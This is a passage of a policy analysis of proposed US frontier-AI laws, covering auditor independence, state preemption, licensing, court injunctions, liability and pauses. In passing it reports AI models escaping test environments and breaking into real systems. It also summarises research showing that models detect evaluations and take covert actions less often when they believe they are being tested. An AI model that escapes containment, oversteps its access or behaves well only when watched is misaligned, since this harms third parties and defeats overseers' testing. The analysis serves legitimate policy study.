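| Maximum fine for breaking the transparency rules | $1 million a day | $1 million per violation per day |
| Whistleblowers | Reinstatement and double back pay after retaliation | No protection |
| State laws | Three-year override of laws aimed at model development | Override limited to catastrophic-risk rules, with no end date |

Compared with the June draft, the July bill has faster incident reporting and gives developers in the top tier two separate checks, but it sends licensed evaluators to fewer companies. It also drops the June draft's budget of $100 million a year for CAISI and the authority to pay technical experts above the normal federal scale. The July text authorises no money for the Under Secretary beyond fees to cover the cost of registering developers. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*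 (2026) reports that in June the House Science Committee advanced a separate bill to put CAISI into law. That bill might restore some of the lost capacity.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which published the coalition's letter to the Senate, thought the July bill was better than the draft but objected to the removal of the whistleblower section. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* says whistleblowers would have no way to report a violation. That is slightly too strong, because the bill lets any member of the public, including an employee, report a critical safety incident in confidence. However, the Under Secretary may leave such a report unread, the channel does not cover ordinary breaches of a framework, and the bill would not stop the company from firing the employee. The omission also weakens audits, because auditors depend on staff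 who will talk to them.

The summer's incidents happened just as the sponsors were introducing the FRONTIER Act. In a release from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, Representative Erin Houchin, one of the bill's six sponsors, cited a model that had broken out of its developer's testing environment "just this week". In August another sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add rules on containing models and to have the committee take up the bill in September, according to Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. House committees had approved 11 AI bills between the start of summer and mid-August, but none had reached a vote of the full House, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as pending before the Energy and Commerce Committee.

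On 19 November Trahan released a summary of an updated version of the bill, with the full text to follow (Targeted News Service). The revisions would have the government assign evaluators to developers, let it issue corrective orders, extend reporting to near misses, and set up an Office of AI Security. Three other representatives published their own outline the same day (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), so the FRONTIER Act may not remain the only bipartisan AI safety bill in the House.

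Corrective orders address the most obvious fault in the July text, which is that a developer could receive a list of weaknesses and decline to fix them. How much the orders add depends on details such as what evidence they require and whether a developer can keep operating during an appeal.

Near-miss reporting has a good precedent in aviation. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system through which pilots and air traffic controllers report errors, including many that hurt nobody. NASA does not regulate airlines, but the Federal Aviation Administration, which does, generally waives penalties for accidental violations that people report promptly, so they have a reason to speak up before a crash. The July bill counts tampering with or theft of model weights, actual catastrophic harm, loss of control and dangerous deception as critical incidents, but it does not define "loss of control".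 When OpenAI's staff saw an agent reach the internet in late May, they could have decided in good faith that this did not qualify. A near-miss rule would have made that decision much harder to justify, more than a month before the break-in at Hugging Face.

### Who picks the auditor

An auditor that depends on a client for future fees has a reason to be lenient. Under the July bill, the developer and its compliance auditor may hold no financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. An IVO must show that it is independent of the AI industry and disclose its funding. These rules address obvious conflicts of interest, but they do not stop a developer from comparing licensed IVOs and retaining the one known for being most lenient.

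The small number of clients makes this worse. If six companies needed an IVO and three IVOs shared the work evenly, each would have two clients, and losing one would cost it half its income. Accounting firms, by contrast, have thousands of potential clients.

Financial auditors have also had conflicts of interest. Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing Enron in 2000 and about $27 million from other services to the company, which collapsed the following year. Congress responded in 2002 by restricting the other services that auditors could sell to their audit clients and creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the auditors' work. Companies still choose and pay their own auditors. The board's inspectors found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. The board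 picks many of its cases because they look risky, so the average audit is probably better. Still, these failures occurred even though financial auditors have a century of practice, agreed standards and numerical records to check.

Some of the best evidence for assigning auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment run with the state regulator at 473 plants. For about half of them, chosen at random, the regulator assigned the auditor, paid a fixed fee from a central pool and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. Under the old system, auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit even when the true readings were well above it. Auditors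 in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, and the plants cut their pollution.

The experiment supports Trahan's November change, with two reservations. It changed assignment, payment and checking together, so assignment alone might do less. The July bill already lets the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings, which could serve as the second measurement. The more serious reservation is that another inspector can repeat a smokestack reading, but there is no such check on an opinion about whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Assignment removes the auditor's motive to please the developer, but the auditor could still judge the risk wrongly.

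### Too few auditors, and too much to hide

The July bill calls for people who understand frontier models well enough to judge them and are independent of the industry that builds them. Most people with that expertise work for a handful of companies or have recently left one. An IVO may subcontract specialised parts of the work but remains responsible for the result. Subcontracting helps, but several IVOs could end up using the same small testing firm, much as three developers had all turned to Irregular.

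The bill's timetable allows for the shortage, but this creates another weakness. The Under Secretary has 180 days to write the licensing rules. Very large developers must then retain an IVO within a year of the Under Secretary first licensing one that has room for a client, and the first report could come six months later. Even if the Under Secretary issued a licence on the day the rules appeared, the first report might not arrive until two years after enactment. The bill sets no deadline for that first licence, so the duty to retain an IVO never begins if nobody qualifies.

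Supporters of the IVO model expect demand for verifiers to create a supply of them. Andrew Freedman, co-founder of the organisation Fathom, argued for "a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes", in reactions carried by Capitol Releases. The argument for a market is that verifiers can update their methods faster than Congress can amend a statute, and the licensing rules give them a reason to. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence of an IVO whose methods have become obsolete, or whose approved models turn out to be unacceptably risky, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix.

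However, the most a careless IVO would risk is losing its licence, and with it its business. The bill makes an IVO immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model it assessed, unless a victim can prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Without that immunity, perhaps nobody would take the job, because one catastrophe could bankrupt any auditor. The revocation rule may also encourage auditors to protect themselves by listing every conceivable weakness, so that whatever goes wrong is already on the list, which would make their reports less informative for the Under Secretary.

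Trade secrets limit both the auditor and the public. A developer may require the compliance auditor to work on its premises and forbid note-taking and copying. There are decent reasons for these restrictions, since an auditor's laptop holding details of a frontier model would be worth stealing, but they make the audit itself hard to inspect. Inspectors of financial audits work largely from the auditor's files, and an auditor without notes would have few. The rules for IVOs are better because security restrictions on them must be "narrowly tailored" and they must keep supporting materials for at least five years.

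The public would get less information, because a developer can redact trade secrets, security details and its "risk-prevention mechanisms". That last category could cover most of what an outsider would want to know about whether the safeguards work. State attorneys general who opt in can challenge a redaction in an IVO report, and the Under Secretary then has 30 days to decide.

Someone in government therefore has to understand the unredacted version. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX before two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Later investigations faulted the agency's understanding of the flight-control software involved. An Office of AI Security would also be tempted to rely on the people it oversees, especially because the July bill provides no budget.

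### What a test can establish

An honest, expert auditor with full access would still have a sampling problem. If a model misbehaves in a fraction p of its runs, the chance that n independent test runs all look clean is

(1 − p)^n

To have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs with probability p in each run, an auditor needs about 3/p runs. Anthropic searched 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests and found six in which Claude had entered a real organisation's systems, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, an auditor who ran 1,000 tests would have about a 4% chance of seeing it happen at least once, and would need about 70,000 tests for a 95% chance.

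The formula does not fit this case well because the six runs were not independent. They came from a few badly configured set-ups, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in all four of its runs. An auditor who happened to try that set-up would have found the problem on the first day, but one who never thought of leaving the internet connection open could have run a million tests without finding it. Repeating the same test would help the second auditor little. That auditor would need to test a wider range of situations, and nobody can list all the situations a general-purpose model will meet.

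Testing also relies on the model behaving as it would elsewhere. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did well enough that, given one transcript of each kind, it would pick out the test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. Those models are now old, and there is no obvious reason for newer ones to be worse.

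Schoen, Nitishinskaya, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, found that a model can behave differently when it recognises a test. They trained OpenAI's o3 to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or withholding information, and the rate in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also remarked more often that it might be in a test. Altering its written reasoning to show awareness of a test made covert actions less frequent, while removing that awareness made them more frequent. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the model behaving well because it thought it was being tested.

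Anthropic's incidents suggest that a model can also mistake real systems for simulated ones. Claude Mythos 5 broke into real systems after making this mistake. An auditor who saw only the test could reasonably have dismissed the behaviour as part of the exercise. A good test result may therefore overstate a model's safety, and a bad one may be ambiguous.

This is a stronger argument against treating an audit as a certificate of safety than against auditing itself. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not accept high-stakes AI outputs on faith in institutions, without verifiable evidence. People could easily come to take a licensed auditor's signature on faith too. Auditors can more reliably answer questions about the company, such as whether a test environment was connected to the internet, who can halt a training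 run, and what staff did about an alert. Any auditor reading OpenAI's records would have noticed the June alert that staff set aside. But the break-in followed within weeks, so a report every six months would probably have come too late to prevent it. An IVO's duty of "ongoing assessment" might have been quick enough if it included watching alerts as they came in.

### Who else may make rules

Every version of the bill would displace some state law with federal law. This is called preemption, and it has caused as much argument as the audits have.

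The case for a single national rule is that a developer trains a model once and sells it everywhere, so the state with the strictest training rule effectively sets it for the whole country. Fifty sets of audits would also strain the already scarce supply of auditors. OpenAI proposed its own route to a national rule on 2 June, two days before Obernolte and Trahan released their draft. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), an annotated copy of OpenAI's blueprint, describes the plan as "reverse federalism", in which Congress would copy the substance of the California, New York and Illinois measures into federal law and then preempt the states. The White House also wants national rules, but without a new regulator. Its December 2025 order against state AI laws cannot repeal them, so a lasting override needs Congress.

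State rules do not yet differ much. The three state texts that the Future of Privacy Forum compared differ mainly in their reporting deadlines and in Illinois's requirement for an outside audit. A company with billions in revenue can manage these differences. The argument for uniformity is stronger when it concerns the laws that the next twenty states might pass.

As a compromise, the June draft proposed a three-year freeze on any state law specifically aimed at developing AI models, whether or not the federal bill dealt with the same subject. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that the draft reopened the fight between the states and the Trump administration. An expiry date forces Congress to revisit the subject and gives industry a reason to support a workable successor. But the freeze would have suspended a California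 law that makes developers disclose summaries of their training data, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, which found industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed to the draft. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), one safety group said the plan did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". WBUR's *Rep. Lori Trahan is working across the aisle on AI regulation* (2026) recounts how Trahan went on the radio to answer fellow Democrats who thought the plan would fail to rein in the companies.

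Three years is also a long time in this field. A freeze that began in June 2023 would have ended in June 2026, after most of the events that prompted the current proposals.

The third option, which Consumer Reports and the rest of the Senate letter's coalition support, is a federal floor that leaves stricter state rules in force. The best argument for it is the recent record. States passed frontier-model laws while Congress passed none, and the legal newsletter IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* says it is probably no coincidence that the June draft followed so soon after Illinois's legislature acted. If states could not act first, Congress would lose both the state laws it can draw on and the pressure to pass its own. However, a floor gives up uniformity, since the strictest state could still set the rule for everyone.

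Not all consumer advocates side with the coalition. In July the sponsors narrowed preemption to rules on developers' disclosures, outside audits and incident reporting, and only where those rules concern catastrophic risk. States would keep their authority over child safety, consumer protection, privacy and their own purchases of AI. The advocacy group Public Knowledge objected to the June version but now supports the bill, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office. ARI still objects to displacing any state safeguards.

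The July version is narrower than the June freeze, but it is permanent, and its wording could be disputed in court. It would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in the three subjects. California could argue that its existing law is not new, but a developer would answer that the word "enforce" is meant to cover existing laws.

If the developer won, preemption would apply from the day of enactment, because the text doesn't delay its start. The federal duties to publish a framework and undergo a compliance audit begin a year later, and the first IVO report might take two years. During that time, the largest developers would be under weaker framework and audit rules than they are today. Congress could avoid this by making each state rule lapse only when its federal replacement takes effect.

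Under either reading, a state attorney general who opts in would receive the incident and IVO reports and could sue for the same penalties of up to $1 million a day. That could matter a good deal if a federal administration had little interest in enforcing the Act, although a state's case would be put on hold as soon as the US Attorney General sued over the same violations.

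## Government approval and the power to stop a model

An audit report can stop a model only if somebody has the authority to act on it. Proposals to "block" dangerous models give governments that authority in four different forms, which people often discuss as if they were one. A government can require developers to get its approval before they train a model, or before they release it. It can require no approval for either step and instead order a dangerous model off the market. Or it may have to ask a judge for an injunction, a court order that forbids a company from doing something.

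| Power | Who must prove what | How fast it works | Does it reach models used only inside the company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before training | The developer must show that it can safely train and contain a model that does not exist yet | Nothing starts until the regulator answers | Yes |
| Approval before release | The developer must show that the finished model is safe enough | Nothing ships until the regulator answers | No, unless the law treats internal use as a release |
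| Order to withdraw | The agency must find a violation or a danger, and the developer can appeal | Days, perhaps hours | Only if the order can cover use as well as sale |
| Court injunction | The agency must convince a judge | Days for an emergency order, months for a full case | Only if the statute covers use as well as release |

Approval and injunction rules differ most when the evidence is unclear. An approval rule holds a model back until it is proven safe, while an injunction rule lets people keep using it until the government proves its case. No test can yet measure catastrophic risk precisely, so many real cases will be unclear and will be decided by who bears the burden of proof.

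Approval before training is the hardest of these powers to apply. A regulator can check the planned computation, the security of the data centre and the isolation of the test environments, but it can only guess at the model's abilities, so in practice it would be licensing the company. Approval before training is also the only power certain to cover unreleased models, and most of the models behind the Hugging Face break-in were unreleased. An order or an injunction could have stopped those test runs only if officials had known about them.

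China already requires a form of approval before release. Since August 2023, companies there have had to pass a security assessment and file their models with the Cyberspace Administration before offering a chatbot to the public. China's experience shows that a large AI industry can operate under prior approval. But because the review concentrates on political content, it provides little evidence about whether officials can judge catastrophic risk.

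### The licensing proposals of 2023

Licensing forbids an activity until a public authority has approved it. The idea became prominent in the American debate in May 2023, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to take the licence away. In September, the subcommittee's leaders, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, published a framework under which an independent oversight body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models.

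In *Frontier AI Regulation* (July 2023), Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues argued that dangerous abilities can appear without warning, that developers struggle to keep a released model from being misused, and that abilities spread quickly once one company has them. They wanted safety standards, reporting to government and enforcement, with licensing as the most demanding option. Their point about spread is the best reason to act before release, because a later order can't recall weights that people have already copied.

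Licensing bills did not get far. In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, announced a model bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, which would have required permits for the most powerful systems. Mowshowitz went through the bill at the time in *RTFB*. California's legislature instead passed SB 1047, which would have let the state attorney general ask a court for an injunction against a dangerous model, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous".

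### Bills that stop short of a licence

Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 Senate bill superficially resembles a licensing law. Developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations must join an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy and hand over what the department requests, which may include code, training data and model weights. Deploying such a system without taking part carries a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

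But the bill sets no standard that a model must pass, so a developer that cooperates fully may release its model even after an alarming report. The bill also defines deployment as giving access to people outside the developer's custody, so the prohibition doesn't cover internal use. The programme mainly produces evidence for Congress, and the department must send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days. This order is sensible if Congress acts on the plan. Otherwise, the department will know a lot about the models but have no authority to stop them.

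A bill giving the government 45 days of access before release had the same limitation, and opponents still blocked it. Compulsory access would improve on the 30 days that developers may offer under the June 2026 executive order, since a company with something to hide could not opt out. But testers who found a serious danger on day 44 would have only one day to persuade the company to delay the release, so the government would also need the power to extend the access period.

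Senate negotiators came closer to a real power to stop a model in September 2026. Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were near agreement on a bill when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*, which relays Punchbowl's reporting. Anthropic wanted mandatory public disclosure of risks and objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing injunction power. The account relies on unnamed sources, but it is consistent with the bill Anthropic was drafting that month.

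Two other designs are less developed. Senator Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, has published principles for addressing catastrophic risk. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that they appeared on the same day as a House Democrat's draft on lawsuits against developers. The SAFE AI Act is still an outline. Disputes start when a drafter has to specify who must prove what, as Anthropic found in October. It is easier to agree in an outline that somebody should be able to stop a dangerous model.

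### Anthropic's framework and its draft bill

Anthropic wrote two designs within four months. The June framework leaves many choices to legislators, but it is fairly specific about what would let the government act. An agency would read the developer's documents and the outside evaluation, and could step in if it found one of four faults:

- the developer had not completed and published the required documents and evaluations;
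- the evaluator was not independent or qualified enough;
- the evaluator had too little time or access to do the job properly;
- the developer's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophic harm from the models as deployed, even with safeguards active.

Three of these faults do not require proof of danger. A developer that obstructed its evaluator could be barred from releasing its next model even if nobody had shown any model to be harmful, so the framework puts part of the burden of proof on the developer. The remedies are fines, a ban on deploying further covered models until the developer corrects the fault and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

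Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was blunter in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay published alongside the framework. He wrote that the government should block or reverse the release of models that fail high safety standards, much as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does with aircraft.

The draft bill that Politico published on 16 October is much weaker on this point. Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, notes that the 37-page draft never mentions Anthropic and still has blanks for penalties. The company has since acknowledged the bill, which "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework", according to a statement in Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026).

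| | June framework | October draft |
|---|---|---|
| Ground for acting | Any of the four faults | A foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, loss of control or a cyberattack |
| Who decides | An agency, or a court if legislators prefer | One federal court in Washington, on a petition from the Commerce Department |
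| What the government can obtain | Fines, a ban on further models, limits on current ones | A suspension of 45 days at first |
| Evaluators | Standards, and possibly licences | Registration with Commerce, without a licence |
| Urgent reports | Developers report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Evaluators report imminent risks within 72 hours |

The October draft has some advantages over the framework. It requires outside evaluations every 180 days, while the framework asks only for regular ones. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, is scathing about the draft overall but considers its provisions on company security and containment failures good. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the court could block a model's use as well as its release, which might extend its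 power to models that never leave the company.

### A serious danger that is not imminent

Suppose an evaluator examines a model already on sale and concludes that it can help a trained biologist get past most of the hard steps in making a dangerous pathogen. The model's safeguards stop most requests for this help, but not all. Nobody knows of a plot, but the evaluator estimates a 3% chance that someone will use the model to kill more than 50 people over the next two years.

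Under the June framework, the agency could act if 3% counts as a "significant" risk, which the framework does not define. It could then fine the developer and hold back its next model. It could take the dangerous model itself off the market only in an "extreme" case, so customers might keep using that model while a successor with better safeguards was held back. The framework also offers legislators an option called "cabined discretion", under which the agency could not act on its own assessment of the risk. If legislators chose this option and a qualified evaluator called the risk moderate, the agency could not act even if its own scientists disagreed.

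Under the October draft, Commerce would probably lose. The risk is foreseeable, since the evaluator foresaw it, but a 3% chance over two years is about one in 24,000 on any given day, which a judge would struggle to call imminent. The danger would become imminent once somebody started building the weapon. By then that person might already have the model's instructions, so a court that waits for imminence in cases like this may act too late for stopping the model to help.

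Would a suspension be worth it? Say the model earns $10 billion a year and the attack would cost $100 billion. Forty-five days off the market costs about $1.2 billion in revenue. The pause alone avoids 45 days of risk:

3% × (45 / 730) × $100 billion ≈ $185 million

On those figures, the suspension isn't worth its cost. But if the developer uses the time to repair the safeguards and cuts the remaining risk from 3% to 1%, the saving is about $2 billion, which covers the cost. Because almost all of the suspension's value comes from the repairs, a useful order would last until the developer fixes the problem, and the law would need to allow such an order before the danger was imminent.

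The FRONTIER Act, which critics cite as the stronger bill, has much the same gap. Its July text does not require the government to go to court, but it also limits suspension to imminent risks. The corrective orders in Trahan's November revisions would suit this case much better.

### The argument over the burden of proof

Critics objected most to the court procedure. Commerce would have to make its own detailed case, separate from the evaluator's report, and the court would decide every question "without deference" to either. American courts usually defer to agencies on technical matters. In a 1983 case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court held that a court reviewing an agency's scientific predictions must generally be "at its most deferential".

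The judge would also have to weigh the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that the draft does not also tell the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model alone. He is right, but the objection is perhaps overstated, because a judge who reached that stage would already have found an imminent risk to more than 50 people and would be very unlikely to overlook it. The requirement that the risk be imminent seems a bigger obstacle to an order than the one-sided list of harms.

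Critics also object that the bill would take away government powers. It bars any other agency or official from suspending a model, and Hashim reports that it would also stop state legislatures and courts from doing so on catastrophic-risk grounds. A dangerous model could become harder to stop than it is today. The bill would also prevent Commerce from ever setting standards for evaluators or for what counts as safe. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects unlicensed evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price.

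*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a statement in which Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics. Cimino said the draft was a translation of the June ideas for a few congressional offices and left out some of what the company wants. He said its risk thresholds came from California law. He called the power to halt a model substantial and said courts should guard it against abuse, but that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". He also promised to rewrite the preemption language.

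The fear of abuse is reasonable, because an official who can switch off a company's main product can also threaten to do so. Hashim accepts that a "capricious executive branch" has targeted Anthropic. Mowshowitz also takes the risk seriously, but argues that the government already intervenes, as it did with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and that a formal power that could be challenged quickly would be better than ad hoc pressure.

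Cimino's comparison with workplace safety is less convincing. The US Labor Department must ask a court to shut down an imminently dangerous workplace, but its inspectors can cite and fine an employer for a serious hazard that is not imminent, and order the employer to correct it. The injunction is for emergencies that can't wait for this process. The October draft includes the emergency power but no equivalent process for dangers that are not imminent.

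Anthropic's own June document suggests a compromise. When danger is imminent, the agency could impose a provisional remedy that lapses after a set period unless a court upholds it. This would stop the model before the dispute is argued, as Mowshowitz wants, and still give the developer a court hearing within weeks. The October draft dropped this provision, and it is hard to see why.

Amodei has since moved towards the critics. In late November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined principles for legislation, including testing by government agencies or organisations they license. Under these principles, the government could block commercial releases and "internal frontier training/deployments" that present an unacceptable risk, after a well-defined administrative process. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports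 that Amodei also wants federal law mainly to set minimum standards.

"Unacceptable" covers the 3% case far better than "imminent", and the power over internal models goes beyond the October text. The forecasting group AI Futures Project supports it. In the group's response, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) doubts that any procedure can avoid contested judgement calls, given the state of risk assessment, but would still rather the government made them than the companies. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* is an early outline, though, and the October draft shows how much can change between an outline and a bill.

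### Aircraft, drugs and reactors

**Aircraft.** No airline may fly passengers in a new design until the FAA has certified it, which can take five to nine years. The agency can also ground a certified aircraft on its own authority. It grounded the Boeing 737 MAX three days after the second crash, later than regulators in China and Europe did. The plane stayed grounded for 20 months while Boeing worked to satisfy the agency. This is a good precedent for letting a regulator order a halt first and then requiring the manufacturer to prove that its product is safe.

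Aviation regulation is a worse precedent for testing AI models than for a regulator's legal powers. Engineers design aircraft so that a catastrophic failure should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and they can estimate this rate by testing parts and combining the results. Nobody knows how to divide a language model into parts with known failure rates, so a regulator could copy the FAA's legal powers and still have nothing comparable to measure.

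**Drugs.** The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also requires manufacturers to show that a drug is safe and effective before selling it. Amodei says drugs usually take seven to eight years to get through the regulatory pipeline, and he wants that time shortened. A similar delay would be unworkable for AI models, which developers replace within months. Developers also update their models after release, so a regulator would have to decide which changes need new approval.

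A less well-known part of drug law fits AI better. A company that wants to start testing a drug in people must notify the FDA and wait 30 days, and may then begin unless the agency objects. This lets the regulator stop a dangerous trial without making every company wait for explicit approval. The same rule could apply to AI training runs or internal deployment.

The law also lets the health secretary suspend an approved drug at once if it is an "imminent hazard". A secretary has used that power once, in 1977, against the diabetes drug phenformin. The power may have done more good than that single use, since manufacturers usually withdraw a drug when the FDA asks, but the FDA also has other powers to back up its request. Anthropic's October draft would make a similar emergency power the government's main way to stop a model.

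A US company needs a federal licence before it builds a nuclear reactor, which makes nuclear licensing the closest parallel to approval before training. Regulators took nearly four years to approve the two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. A training run is easier to hide than a reactor, and its worst outcome is disputed, whereas regulators know the physics of a reactor's worst accident reasonably well.

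Amodei rejects this analogy for now but expects that it may fit later, when the most powerful systems may look like "weaponizable nuclear materials". If it does, waiting for clear evidence is risky. A law requiring approval before training takes time to pass and more time to staff, and the evidence that persuades Congress might come from the model the law should have stopped.

### Who gains from a licence, and who can run one

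The oldest objection to licensing is that it protects companies that already have licences. If an application costs $20 million regardless of the applicant's size, a company with $50 billion in revenue spends 0.04% of it on applying, while one with $50 million spends 40%. Many people were suspicious of Altman's 2023 testimony for this reason.

Size thresholds address most of this objection. For any developer that Anthropic's framework covers, the same application would cost at most 4% of annual AI revenue or 2% of annual research spending. The objection has more force against the Sanders–Casar bill, which has no reported size test. Thresholds do little about waiting time. While the regulator reviews a challenger's new model, the challenger earns nothing from it, and the incumbent keeps selling its approved model.

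**Regulatory capture.** An agency can come to serve the industry it oversees, especially when it relies on that industry for information and its staff hope to work there. Industry influence can start before a law passes, as it did when Anthropic gave Congress draft text for a law that would regulate it. But this doesn't settle the case against licensing, because companies can shape a weak law just as easily, and critics say Anthropic did so here.

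A government can also misuse the agency by approving models from developers it favours and stalling the others. To limit this, the June framework requires the agency to hold equally capable models to the same standards and gives developers an expedited appeal. These rules would help against blatant favouritism, but would do less about a delay that officials could blame on a difficult review.

Amodei concedes the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions. An approval rule at least makes the developer supply that information, because an incomplete application won't be approved. An injunction requires more of the government, because the agency needs enough expertise to build a case and the judge needs enough to decide it. Mowshowitz adds that an evaluator chosen by the laboratory may be the government's only source of information from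 inside the company. Letting Commerce rely on a licensed evaluator's findings in court would ease the shortage of expertise, but the October draft gives those findings no special weight.

**Delay.** A 90-day review could use up a leading US company's whole lead if only that company had to wait, since Amodei wrote in November that these companies "are rarely more than a few months apart". If every covered developer waits equally, their order changes little, but customers wait longer and the country's lead over foreign rivals shrinks. Longer queues would do more damage. Congress could limit them with a deadline, but it would then have to decide whether a model can be released if the regulator misses it. Allowing release would mean that an overworked agency approves models by accident, while requiring the developer to keep waiting would let the agency kill a product by doing nothing.

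**Open-weight models.** Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, so approval before release is the government's last chance to stop such a model. These developers object that they would fail any review that required them to monitor the model or be able to switch it off, because they can do neither after publishing. They are right, and this seems a good reason to refuse approval for a model that could help someone cause a catastrophe. Refusing approval for weaker models would be a serious loss, since many outside researchers depend on open weights. A domestic licence also can't stop a foreign company from posting weights online.

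### Liability and insurance instead of approval

Liability leaves developers free to release what they like but makes them pay for the damage. The victim usually has to prove that the developer was careless and that this caused the harm, and lawsuits take years. But the government doesn't have to predict harm, and victims can sue over an internal test as well as a product. The House Democrat's draft reported by Law360 would make such suits easier.

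The trouble is that a company can't pay out more than it is worth. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, an expected loss of $10 billion. If the developer is worth $100 billion, its shareholders stand to lose at most

1% × $100 billion = $1 billion

A $3 billion safeguard that removed the risk would be well worth the money for everyone except the shareholders. Liability works well for ordinary harm but becomes less effective as the harm grows, and most of these proposals are motivated by the largest harms.

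The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a way around this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts would award punitive damages when a failure caused harm the developer could afford to compensate but could have caused a disaster too large to compensate. The Hugging Face break-in would be a natural test, since its damage was modest and the behaviour behind it could have done far more. Courts would still have to measure catastrophic risk, because they would need to estimate how likely the disaster had been.

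Amodei would keep liability alongside regulation, writing that neither is enough alone. He argues that developers should pay when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have obeyed AI law. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this passage with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Liability would also help with the 3% case. A developer that received the evaluator's warning and changed nothing would struggle to convince a jury that it had been careful, even if no judge could have blocked the model.

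With compulsory insurance, some of the judgement would happen before release. If a developer needed cover to release a model, an insurer would have to assess the model first, charge more for weak safeguards and perhaps refuse cover. The insurer would then be approving models in place of a regulator. It would have a better incentive to judge well than most auditors have, because it would lose its own money if it judged badly.

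But insurers price risk from past losses, and there have been no AI catastrophes. They also limit what they will pay. US reactor operators must buy about $500 million of private insurance for each site. Beyond that they share a pool of roughly $16 billion, and the law caps their liability at that point. The 2011 Fukushima accident has cost Japan well over $100 billion. Nuclear insurers have studied a fairly well-understood machine for almost seventy years and still cover only a small part of the worst case. AI insurers would probably cover less at first, so premiums would reflect the insurer's maximum payout and not most of the damage from a catastrophe.

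## Pausing, slowing or banning the most advanced development

Licences and insurance deal with one model at a time. Other proposals would slow or stop the most advanced development as a whole, because their sponsors think companies are improving models faster than anyone is learning to control them. People tend to call all of these proposals a "pause", but they differ in what developers must stop doing and what would let them start again.

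| Form | What developers must do | What ends it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pause | Stop certain work | A date | The 2023 open letter, which asked for at least six months |
| Conditional pause | Stop certain work | An event, such as a new law or a working regulator | The Sanders–Casar pause on advanced AI |
| Pacing | Carry on, but more slowly | Nothing in particular, since regulators adjust the limits as they learn | A waiting period before a new model may help build the next one |
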